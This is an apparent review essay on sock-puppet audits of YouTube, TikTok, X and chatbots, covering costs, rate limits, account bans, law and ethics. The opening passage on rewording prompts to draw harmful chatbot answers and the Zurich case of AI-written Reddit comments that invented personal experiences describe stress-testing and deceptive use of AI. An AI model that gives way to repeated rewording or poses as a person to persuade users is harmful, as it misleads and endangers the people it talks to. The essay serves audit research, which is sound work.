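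Trying several wordings of a question distorts estimates of how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one attempt in five, whatever the wording. A tester who tries three wordings will get at least one harmful answer 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Both 20% and 49% are accurate, but the second describes persistent users, and neither measures how many teenagers ask the question.

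Auditors can disclose the steering by writing the rules for rewording in advance and reporting first attempts separately from later ones. They can also run the same persona with a harmless goal, such as help with homework, to see whether the chatbot raises dangerous subjects unprompted. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this with their open-ended prompts. On the website, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o when the user was exploring an idea than when the user showed signs of mania or raised a conspiracy theory. But only a few of the 14 openings were open-ended, too few to tell whether GPT-5's safeguards depend on obvious warning signs.

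## Account bans, rate limits and cost

Researchers can rarely run as many accounts as they need to answer their questions. Each account needs a sign-up, a network connection, a machine to run on and often a language model to choose its actions, and the platform may ban the account before it produces enough data.

### Where the money and time go

Creating accounts is often the first obstacle, because platforms use anti-bot puzzles and ask for phone numbers. For *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) bought YouTube accounts from Google through Workspace for $8 per account per month. Haroon and colleagues ran roughly 100,000 puppets without accounts. At that price, giving each puppet an account would have cost about $800,000 for one month.

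Phone checks seem to be a smaller obstacle for manipulators. The University of Cambridge, which tracks what sellers charge to verify fake accounts by text message, found that verification is almost as cheap for the United States and Britain as for Russia, while SIM costs and photo ID rules make it expensive for Japan and Australia. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents. These sellers supply scammers and influence campaigns, so their prices don't indicate what a research team should expect to pay.

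The network connections and machine time an audit needs depend on what its accounts watch. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* lists 100 fixed network addresses and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a month for its 68 accounts. Each account browsed for up to an hour a day, so the main phase took up to 1,000 account-hours. A faster computer would not have shortened this, because videos play in real time. YouTube audits can take thousands of machine hours because many videos last an hour or more.

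Auditors who use a language model also pay for each decision it makes. On X, Morosini and colleagues sent each post to GPT-4o separately, making about 243,000 calls. At a hypothetical half a cent per call, the total would be about $1,200, or $1.50 per account. Long chatbot conversations cost more because the model simulating the user processes the whole conversation again before each message. Counting repeats, it processes 190 earlier exchanges over 20 turns and 780 over 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the amount processed.

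Repairs are harder to budget for. Wang and colleagues wrote six collection programs for the websites of three chatbots. Each program relied on signals specific to one company's page to tell when an answer was complete, so a redesign could break it. The researchers also had to replace some runs of the everyday-scenarios benchmark because the prompts lacked a one-line instruction. As a result, the final results on that benchmark for three of the seven systems date from 24 May, more than two months after those for the other four. Comparisons between each website and its API are still fair, because both received the questions together, but comparisons between systems are less fair.

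### Why no audit can follow every path

Chandio and colleagues found that YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations with each video. Watching any of them changes the puppet's history, so auditors need a new, identically trained puppet for each path they follow.

With 40 choices at each of ten steps, there are 40¹⁰ paths, so an audit that used a separate puppet for each path would require about 10.5 quadrillion puppets.

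Chandio and colleagues followed five paths from each starting video. One puppet always took the first recommendation, one always took the last, and three took set routes through the middle of the list. Each puppet recorded all the recommendations it was offered, although it followed only one. If each page offers exactly 40 videos, the five puppets can see at most this much of the tree:

| Step | Recommendations in the full tree | Seen by five puppets | Share seen |
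|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 200 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 64,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10.5 quadrillion | 200 | Almost none |

An audit constrained by account bans, rate limits and cost may still collect enough data to estimate what YouTube offers a viewer who follows a particular rule, such as always accepting the first recommendation, but it cannot show that no path leads to an extremist video.

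The depth of the search also affects the results. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. The variety of channels fell from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. Two audits that stop at different depths could therefore disagree about whether YouTube favours popular videos, even if both collected their data correctly.

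### Testing cheaper methods on YouTube

Chandio and colleagues tested whether common shortcuts change what an audit finds. They trained each puppet on 32 videos, played one more video (the seed), and then followed the recommendations. One training set had fringe videos averaging 25,000 views, and the other had popular videos on the same topics averaging 5.9 million. The two seeds, one obscure and one popular, were on unrelated topics.

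For each test, they ran puppets in step with one another and changed one setting. They then calculated how far the difference between settings exceeded the noise floor for the number of views, the variety of channels and the similarity of the video descriptions. The results for views were:

| What changed | Extra difference in average views | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, with popular seed | 0.84 million | 0.34 to 1.33 |
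| Training set, with obscure seed | 1.82 million | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, after popular training | 1.51 million | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after fringe training | 2.87 million | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Logged-in account or cookies only | 0.05 million | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 million | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 million | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 million | −2.10 to 0.43 |

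A negative figure means that identical puppets differed from each other more than puppets with different settings did, so there is no sign of an effect.

Puppets that kept YouTube's cookies without logging in did as well as puppets with accounts, and the researchers found no significant effect of watch time. They conclude that auditors can avoid paying for accounts and watch as little as 10% of each video. They suggest that YouTube may count a video once the viewer has watched for a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, rather than a fixed percentage.

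These conclusions are stronger than the evidence. Each null result comes from comparing only four recommendation trees with four others, and the intervals are wide. The interval for cookies extends to 0.99 million views, which is more than the estimated effect of replacing the whole training set when the seed was popular. The researchers compared watching 100% of a video with watching 50%, 50% with 25%, and 25% with 10%, but did not directly compare 100% with 10%, so they could have missed several small effects that add up.

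The seed affected the number of views more than the 32 training videos did. This suggests that one recent video can outweigh much of a puppet's history, and that an auditor who chooses the seed carelessly may mostly measure the seed's effect. However, the puppets collected recommendations while watching videos, when YouTube has an obvious reason to suggest related ones. The homepage may depend more on history, as it seemed to in Haroon and colleagues' audit.

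Chandio and colleagues found that clearing an account's watch history significantly changed its recommendations, so auditors may be able to reuse accounts. But they compared the cleared accounts with trained ones, not with new ones, and they acknowledge that Google may keep data after a user clears the history.

The tests may also be out of date. The recommendations included videos about Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, whose trial was in 2022, and YouTube may since have changed how it treats logged-out viewers or short views. Before choosing the cheaper method, an auditor could repeat the comparison in a pilot with a few puppets that have accounts and a few that use only cookies. The watch-time result is a poor guide to TikTok, where skipping videos clearly changed the feed in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

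Chandio and colleagues wanted to explain why YouTube audits contradict each other. Haroon and colleagues found a right-wing tilt, while Ibrahim and colleagues reported a left-wing one in 2023. Chandio and colleagues point out that these audits differed in account type, watch time and choice of seed. In their own experiments, they found no significant effect of account type or watch time, so their results support only the choice of seed as an explanation.

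### How long a chatbot audit takes

Rate limits restrict how quickly an auditor can ask a chatbot questions. In their comparison of websites and APIs, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's own limit.

Their test had 1,458 prompts, counting both sides of each moral conflict, or 7,290 over five trials. At 150 prompts every three hours, one system takes

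7,290 / 150 × 3 = 146 hours

or about six days of continuous work. Five trials of all 28,659 questions in the original general benchmarks would take 2,866 hours, or about four months, which is why the researchers used a shorter selection.

These times assume one limit for each system. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the limit applied per account, but their schedule suggests it applied per account or per browser session. They collected five trials of 600 prompts, 3,000 in total, from Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 and 22 May. A single limit of 150 prompts every three hours would have allowed 2,400 in two full days.

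If the limit applied to each account, the minimum times depend on how many systems shared the accounts:

| Chatbot | Systems tested | Accounts | Time for 1,458 prompts, five trials | Time for 28,659 questions, five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 | 5 | 2.4 days | 48 days |
| Claude | 3 | 3 | 6.1 days | 119 days |
| Gemini | 2 | 3 | 4.1 days | 80 days |

In practice, the work took much longer, with 25 days of collection spread over 11 weeks. This matters for the results as well as the budget, because scores from March and May may come from different versions of the same product.

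Conversations use up a message limit faster than single questions. An account limited to 150 messages every three hours could complete at most 60 conversations of 20 turns in a day. Running fewer trials would save time but give a less reliable estimate of how much a chatbot's answers vary.

### When bans bias the results

Losing accounts at random makes an audit less precise. On X, sign-up failures reduced Morosini and colleagues' groups from 20 accounts to about 15, which makes standard errors roughly 16% larger. The accounts that started were active for a median of 12 days, and only 9.7% were active for at least 21 of the 24 days. Together they produced 9,733 account-days, about half of what 826 accounts could have produced in 24 days.

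Bans can also create a false result if they affect one group more than another. Suppose an audit compares 20 puppets with a stated age of 16 and 20 with a stated age of 25. In each group, violent videos make up 40% of the feed for ten puppets and 10% for the other ten, so both groups average 25%. The platform then bans six of the 16-year-old puppets with the most violent feeds. The average for the remaining 14 is

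(4 × 40% + 10 × 10%) / 14 = 18.6%

The audit now seems to show that the platform protects minors from violent videos, although it treated both ages alike until the bans.

This problem can occur even when both groups lose the same number of accounts. If the platform also banned the six 25-year-old puppets with the least violent feeds, each group would have lost six accounts, but the 25-year-olds' average would rise to 31.4% and the false gap would double.

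Bans can even leave an audit without a comparison, as when TikTok banned the bots that Baumann and colleagues had planned to use as a baseline.

Morosini and colleagues checked whether X had interrupted some groups more than others. Accounts in the four groups were active for an average of 12.8 to 13.4 days, with no significant differences between groups. Uneven bans are therefore unlikely to explain their results, but the accounts that stopped early may still have had unusual feeds.

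They did not apply the same test to failures at sign-up. They argue that these failures cannot cause bias because the accounts in each group are interchangeable. That is true only if the reason for a failure has nothing to do with what X would have shown the account. Each group was meant to have 280 accounts, and the failures were somewhat uneven:

| Group | Accounts that started | Failed at sign-up |
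|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 219 | 22% |
| Different location | 191 | 32% |
| Different age | 209 | 25% |
| Different gender | 207 | 26% |

If failures were independent, differences this large among the four groups would occur by chance about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence of a real difference and does not show that the results are biased. But X may have rejected accounts whose connections or details looked suspicious, so the location group's results call for more caution than the others.

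Auditors can check for bias by comparing the banned accounts' feeds before the bans with the surviving accounts' feeds on the same days. In the invented example, the banned 16-year-old puppets would stand out because 40% of their videos were violent. Auditors should also keep a banned account's earlier data in the study.

Auditors can calculate how much the missing data could matter. If the six lost puppets would have averaged between 10% and 40% violent videos, the average for all 20 would lie between 16% and 25%. That range includes the other age group's 25%, so the audit has not shown a difference between the ages.

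Changes over time need a similar check. If violent videos become rarer during an audit, the platform may be recommending fewer of them, or it may have banned the accounts that saw the most. Auditors can tell which explanation is right by following only the accounts that lasted the whole audit, although those accounts may not be typical of the original group.

### When a platform treats suspected bots differently

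A platform that suspects an account is a bot could ignore its likes or personalise its feed less instead of banning it, and the researchers might not notice. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* acknowledges that TikTok may treat new bot accounts differently, for example by showing them more varied videos. The main text reports no bans and an appendix reports one, but the low number does not prove that TikTok treated the accounts like those of ordinary users.

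A platform may ignore the behaviour of accounts it suspects are bots, which weakens null results more than positive ones. If a puppet watches gaming videos and its feed then fills with them, the platform must be using at least some of its behaviour. If the feed doesn't change, the platform may not personalise on that behaviour, or it may be ignoring the puppet as a suspected bot.

Running identical accounts can reveal uneven treatment. Wang and colleagues put the same 200 questions about stereotypes to three accounts per provider, asking each question three times. Scores differed by little more than one percentage point among the Claude accounts and among the Gemini accounts. The three accounts using ChatGPT's GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But the API scored 91.4%, so an auditor who had only the lowest-scoring account would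 have found that the website scored slightly lower than the API instead of higher.

Comparing puppets with one another cannot reveal a problem that affects all of them, so researchers also need accounts that the platform is less likely to suspect. People could operate a few new accounts by hand, following the same behaviour policy as the software. A difference between the two sets of feeds would suggest that automation affects what the platform recommends. Volunteers could repeat the test on accounts they have used for years, but those accounts' histories would also affect the results. Either check would take 150 hours of work if ten people each used TikTok for an hour a day for 15 days.

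Chandio and colleagues ran a narrower test on YouTube. Some of their puppets clicked on recommendations, while others loaded video URLs directly, which bot-detection software can recognise. The recommendations did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, software controlled both groups, so YouTube could have recognised all the puppets as bots and treated them alike.

Researchers should also check whether the platform recorded what each puppet did. TikTok banned 20 bots in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, and the likes and follows were missing from most accounts afterwards. A technical fault could also cause this, so missing actions do not prove that the platform identified a bot. Either way, the account may not have sent the signals the study was meant to test.

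A sudden change in one of several identical accounts is another warning sign. If its feed becomes much less personalised while its behaviour stays the same, the platform may have started treating it differently. Researchers can report the results with and without that account. They should decide what counts as suspicious before they see the main results. Otherwise, they could exclude an account just because its results weren't what they expected.

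## Law, platform terms and ethics

Most platforms' terms of service ban both false account details and automated access, so a researcher who registers with a false age and lets software scroll through the feed has probably broken both rules. This is usually a breach of contract, so the company can close the account or sue. Computer-misuse laws may also apply if researchers access a system without permission, and fraud laws may apply if they use deception to obtain something of value.

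Privacy law also applies, because sock-puppet accounts record posts and comments by real people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when it is public, and it treats political opinions as especially sensitive. If auditors label comments as left-leaning or right-leaning and keep the usernames, they have made a list of people's political views. They can reduce the privacy risk by deleting usernames they don't need.

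### Sandvig v. Barr

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia on 27 March 2020, deals directly with research that uses false accounts. Four researchers and a media organisation sued in 2016 over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The case is named after Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper defined the sock-puppet audit. By 2020, only a free-speech claim by the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained.

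Wilson and Mislove planned to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They acknowledged that this would break the sites' terms.

Judge John Bates concluded that Wilson and Mislove's plan to use test accounts was not a crime under the CFAA. He held that users lack authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that protects someone else's information. Wilson and Mislove would log in with passwords they had created themselves and would pay any fees. Bates reasoned that terms of service are not such a gate, partly because they are long, change often and are seldom read. He also warned that treating a breach of them as a crime would risk letting each website's owner decide what counts as a crime there.

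The ruling did not give researchers permission to breach contracts. Bates wrote that breaking the terms might still have consequences in civil law. He dismissed the case as moot because the researchers no longer needed First Amendment protection, and he did not decide whether the amendment protects this kind of research. He also left open whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws a user's authorisation, a question that *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020) raises too. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

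Two later developments reduced the criminal risk nationwide, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025). The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and a year later the Justice Department announced a policy against charging good-faith security researchers. Under that policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental sites is also not enough by itself for a federal hacking charge.

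### The remaining risk of fraud

Xiao and colleagues became interested in fraud law while planning a study of online age checks. They had designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but they would still have had to give the systems false information.

The broadest federal law is the wire fraud statute. A prosecutor must prove a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate electronic communication, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded. A sock puppet misrepresents its user over the internet, so a case against an auditor would probably depend on the intent and property requirements.

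Auditors do not usually take money, but a platform could argue that an audit obtained its ranking secrets by deception, since the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can be property. An auditor could respond by citing *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), in which a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over undercover reporting, partly because the only scheme was to expose bad practices.

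The law is also unclear about when misleading a computer counts as fraud. Prosecutors argued that Aaron Swartz committed fraud by changing his computer's network addresses while downloading articles from the JSTOR database. A federal court in California later rejected a similar argument about the use of proxies by Bright Data, a commercial scraper, because internet addresses change anyway.

The legal risk seems low for an audit that only records a feed. It is higher if researchers use deception to avoid paying for a chatbot subscription. It is also higher if they alter an identity document to pass an age check, because separate laws cover false documents. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price, avoid unnecessary deception and consult a lawyer. They also point out that a graduate student on a visa has more to lose than a tenured professor.

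### Lawsuits, bans and safe harbours

Most auditors are more likely to face action from the platform than from a prosecutor. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. According to Xiao and colleagues, people studying generative AI have begun to receive similar threats.

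X sued CCDH, the non-profit that later published *Fake Friend*. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the suit under a state law against using litigation to suppress public debate, and refused to let X recover damages for harm to its reputation. X appealed. The case was about data collection rather than sock puppets, but the court's reasoning about damages could help auditors, who rarely cause a platform any other measurable loss.

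Even a failed lawsuit can discourage research. Xiao and colleagues describe universities that press researchers to drop legally uncertain work, funders that may withdraw support, and publishers that may refuse the results.

Platforms have good reasons to ban fake accounts. Scammers and political manipulators use them, and a detection program cannot determine whether the person behind an account has an ethics board's approval. A blanket exception for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. Regulators also expect platforms to detect fake accounts. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission complained, among other things, that Meta lacked measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically.

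These reasons justify removing suspicious accounts, but they don't justify suing a researcher who has done no harm. A safe harbour would protect researchers who meet set conditions from being sued, while still letting platforms remove suspicious accounts. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whom Xiao and colleagues cite, call for legal protection and technical access for people who examine AI systems. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first proposed in 2021, would protect researchers and journalists who collect data through research accounts, provided they safeguard users' privacy, take reasonable steps to avoid misleading users and don't overburden the platform.

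Researchers should not have to notify the platform in advance, because the company could then recognise their accounts and treat them differently. They could instead register the accounts confidentially with a regulator and disclose them when the study ends. The platform might still ban some accounts in the meantime, but it would have less reason to sue.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

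Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask for data that is already public on the platform, which the research APIs that Bekavac and Mayer tested are meant to provide. Vetted researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections, public health and minors (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

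Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since 29 October 2025, when a delegated act containing the detailed rules took effect. They apply to a national regulator, which checks matters such as their independence and data security before sending the platform a request. Examples in the rules include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of the platform's own experiments. A platform can seek changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

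Records of what real users saw would fill the biggest gap in sock-puppet research. But Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. A table of weekly averages, for example, would not show the order of videos in a teenager's feed.

The Commission has begun to enforce the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government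 will join the legal challenge to the fine.

In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made public data too difficult for researchers to obtain. Meta has since made binding commitments on other parts of its case, covering how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026).

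None of this establishes a right to run sock puppets. The decision against X concerned public data, and a personalised feed that only one account can see may not count as public.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than Bing's 119 million. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Act has no separate category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

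OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations that come with ChatGPT's designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The right to public data may be of little use for studying ChatGPT because most conversations are private. Researchers could learn more from internal records, but sharing these safely would be difficult because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships.

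Even full access would leave some questions for sock puppets:

| Question | Public data | Internal data | Sock puppets |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many public posts discussed an election? | Yes, if the data are complete | Yes | No |
| What did real 16-year-olds see last month? | No | Yes, if the platform kept and releases the records | No |
| Does changing only the stated age change the feed? | No | Only if the platform ran that experiment | Yes, for the accounts tested |
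| Do the platform's statements match what accounts receive? | Rarely | Only if its records are reliable | Yes, for the accounts tested |

The last question also matters for the yearly independent audits that the Act requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found that the auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and it recommends adding tests with simulated users. It cites an earlier finding that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have been misled about how the feed worked.

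Sock puppets could also help check whether enforcement works. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from 6 November 2026, the European Commission raises the concern that the feed keeps showing people more videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. If TikTok changes its recommendations, auditors could run identical accounts before and after the change.

### Effects on users, creators and advertisers

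An audit can be legal and still harm people. Most feed audits deceive a recommender system, but some research with fake accounts deceives users. In a 2011 experiment, Boshmaf and colleagues used 102 bots to connect with more than 8,000 Facebook users, who did not know the accounts were fake. Xiao and colleagues contrast this experiment with Bandy and Diakopoulos's use of eight Twitter puppets. They recommend that an ethics board review studies that deceive users and that researchers tell those users afterwards.

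University ethics boards mainly protect human subjects, so they may exempt an audit that only records a feed. Their approval does not settle whether the audit is legal, although Xiao and colleagues report that many academics assume it does.

Sock puppets affect people even when they never contact anyone. In Haroon and colleagues' YouTube audit, the puppets watched each training video about 418 times on average, though YouTube may not have counted all of these views. That many views would hardly matter to a popular channel, but they could mislead a creator whose videos normally get a few hundred.

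Advertisers may also pay to reach accounts that will never buy anything. The six accounts in the TikTok study of minors and adults saw 543 formal advertisements. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, those advertisements would have cost advertisers $5.43. An audit that uses thousands of accounts, or whose puppets click on advertisements, could cost them much more. Auditors can estimate these costs in a pilot and stop collecting data once they have enough to answer their question.

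### Accounts that pose as minors

The best ethical argument for posing as a minor is that the alternative may be to expose a real child to harmful material. A researcher can use a puppet account to play videos about self-harm for ten days, but could not ethically ask a 13-year-old to watch them.

An audit account that poses as a child can still put other people at risk. Real children may try to befriend it, and adults may approach it for sexual reasons. Auditors can reduce these risks by keeping the profile private, using no photographs of real children and never replying to messages. They also need a plan for handling illegal material, since saving it as evidence could be a crime. Staff who label distressing videos need support.

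Chatbot audits avoid most contact with other users, but if the company sends conversations about suicide to human reviewers, a simulated crisis could take up reviewers' time that a real teenager needs. Short tests with a fixed number of accounts limit this problem.

### Liking and following without posting

Many auditors let their accounts like posts and follow people because platforms use these actions to infer what a user wants. Each like also has a small effect on other users. In Morosini and colleagues' study, GPT-4o liked about 14,000 posts on X, or roughly 17 per account. These likes probably changed little because they were spread across a large platform, but the same number concentrated on a few obscure posts could have helped promote them. This matters most when the posts contain misinformation or encourage self-harm. Where searches are enough to train the account, auditors can avoid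 likes, as Yan and Wu did.

Posting has a more direct effect, because real people may believe a puppet's post, argue with it or act on its advice. None of them has agreed to take part in research. In 2025 moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments to test how persuasive they were. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including surviving rape. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

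Replies would also make an audit harder to interpret, since each account would receive different responses from real people. But auditors cannot use accounts that never post to learn how a platform treats people who do, such as whether it hides their posts from others. Volunteers who already post can help auditors study this by donating records of how many people saw their posts.

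## Whether sock puppets show what real users see

A sock-puppet audit measures what a platform serves to an account that behaves in a certain way. The result's importance to society depends on how many people behave that way. This limitation applies even to an audit with clean accounts, no bans and faultless statistics.

To estimate average exposure across a platform, a researcher has to weight each result by the share of users it represents. An audit measures exposure for a few behaviours but not how common those behaviours are. Suppose an audit finds that an account watching only conspiracy videos gets a feed with 40% conspiracy content. If one user in ten behaves like that, this group adds 4 percentage points to the platform's average, but if one in a thousand does, it adds only 0.04 points.

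Critics often cite Haroon and colleagues' YouTube puppets, which accepted every recommendation. *Auditing the audits* points out that real viewers don't do this. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) criticizes automated accounts more broadly for lacking the authenticity and diversity of real ones.

### The amplification paradox

By 2023, two kinds of research on YouTube seemed to contradict each other. Audits found that following recommendations led accounts to more partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. Studies of real browsing records suggested that people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as links on other websites. To explain why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive its consumption, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*,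 built a simple simulation in which both findings are true.

The simulation has 600 users, arranged from most left-wing to most right-wing, and 600 videos, of which 75 are far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each video has a utility for each user, a number for how much that user would value it. Far-left and far-right videos have high utility for only a few users.

The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing histories are most similar to user i's and scores each video j that i has not watched:

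score(i, j) = Σ [similarity(i, k) × watched(k, j)] / Σ similarity(i, k)

Both sums run over the ten similar users k, and watched(k, j) is 1 if user k has watched video j and 0 otherwise. If the ten similarities add up to 4 and the similarities of the users who watched video j add up to 1, the video's score is 0.25.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first let all the users build up histories by choosing videos they valued. They then gave a user a fresh history of one video and offered 20 recommendations at a time. In one version, the user picked at random, like a puppet that follows recommendations blindly. In the other, the user picked each video with a probability proportional to its utility.

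The difference can be large. Suppose 3 of the 20 videos are far-right and have a utility of 1 for a moderate user, while the other 17 have a utility of 10. A blind follower picks a far-right video 15% of the time. The choosing user picks one 1.7% of the time (3/173).

In the simulation, blind followers saw more and more of both extremes wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose modestly over 20 steps, from about 13% to 17%. The starting share was close to the 12.5% that a random draw from all the videos would give. When users chose by utility, those who started in the centre rarely saw or picked extreme videos, and those who started on the far right picked them no more often than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue.

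Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an "existence proof". It shows that the two sets of findings can both be true, but not that this is what happens on YouTube. They tested only one set of parameters. The users' tastes never change in the model, so it leaves out the possibility that recommendations gradually change what people want, which worries many critics of YouTube.

They also use an unusual definition of amplification, in which a recommender amplifies a topic only if people watch more of it than they would if they chose freely from the whole catalogue. By this definition, a platform that gives a depressed teenager exactly the self-harm videos she is looking for does not amplify self-harm content, though a regulator might still want to stop the platform from showing them to her.

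### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested the question on YouTube itself in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Horta Ribeiro and West were also on this team, so the experiment is not fully independent of the model.

A second problem with audits is that even if a puppet behaves realistically and receives partisan videos, the recommender may not have made its viewing more partisan. The user the puppet imitates might have found equally partisan videos without recommendations. An audit needs to compare what the recommender offers with what that user would otherwise have watched.

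To make their sock puppets behave realistically, the researchers used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos, each watched by a real person. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right news. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full set, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the results to correct for this.

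Four logged-in bots replayed the first 60 videos of each sequence, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One bot then continued with the 60 videos that the person had watched next. The other three followed recommendations, each using a different rule. The researchers repeated most of the experiments two or three times, totaling 1,304 runs.

They scored each video by its channel's political leaning, with positive numbers for the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos within 0.08 of zero counted as centrist, and those above 0.16 as far-right. The gap in the table is the score of the videos on the person's real path minus the score of the videos that the recommendation-following bot watched:

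| Rule for choosing the last 60 videos | Gap | 95% interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video in the sidebar ("up next") | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random video from the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random video from the top 15 on the homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so the real paths were more partisan than the recommended ones. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results, as did one in which the bots subscribed to the person's three most visited channels.

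The direction of the gaps is more reliable than their exact size. They are intercepts from a regression that also includes the person's earlier viewing, so they are not simple averages. The regression also appears to treat the videos within a run as independent observations, which would make the intervals too narrow.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. Haroon and colleagues' findings conflict with this less than they seem to. Their very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, and 48% of the puppets' first eight homepage recommendations were also very right. That is a strong partisan skew compared with a politically mixed homepage, but a move towards the centre compared with what the puppets had watched.

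The experiment compares people who choose videos with the recommender's help to bots that follow only its recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the two the user's "preference", but real people found some of those videos through recommendations, and years of using YouTube may have shaped their tastes. The experiment therefore does not show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. "Moderate" can also mean non-political, since a music video from a channel with a score near zero would lower the average.

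In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. A viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore get rid of most of the recommendations, though not immediately.

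The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube may respond differently at a normal pace. The records also exclude viewing on phones, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content.

### Who watches extremist channels

Audits cannot show how many people watch extremist videos or follow recommendations to them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied this in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), with 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed beside them.

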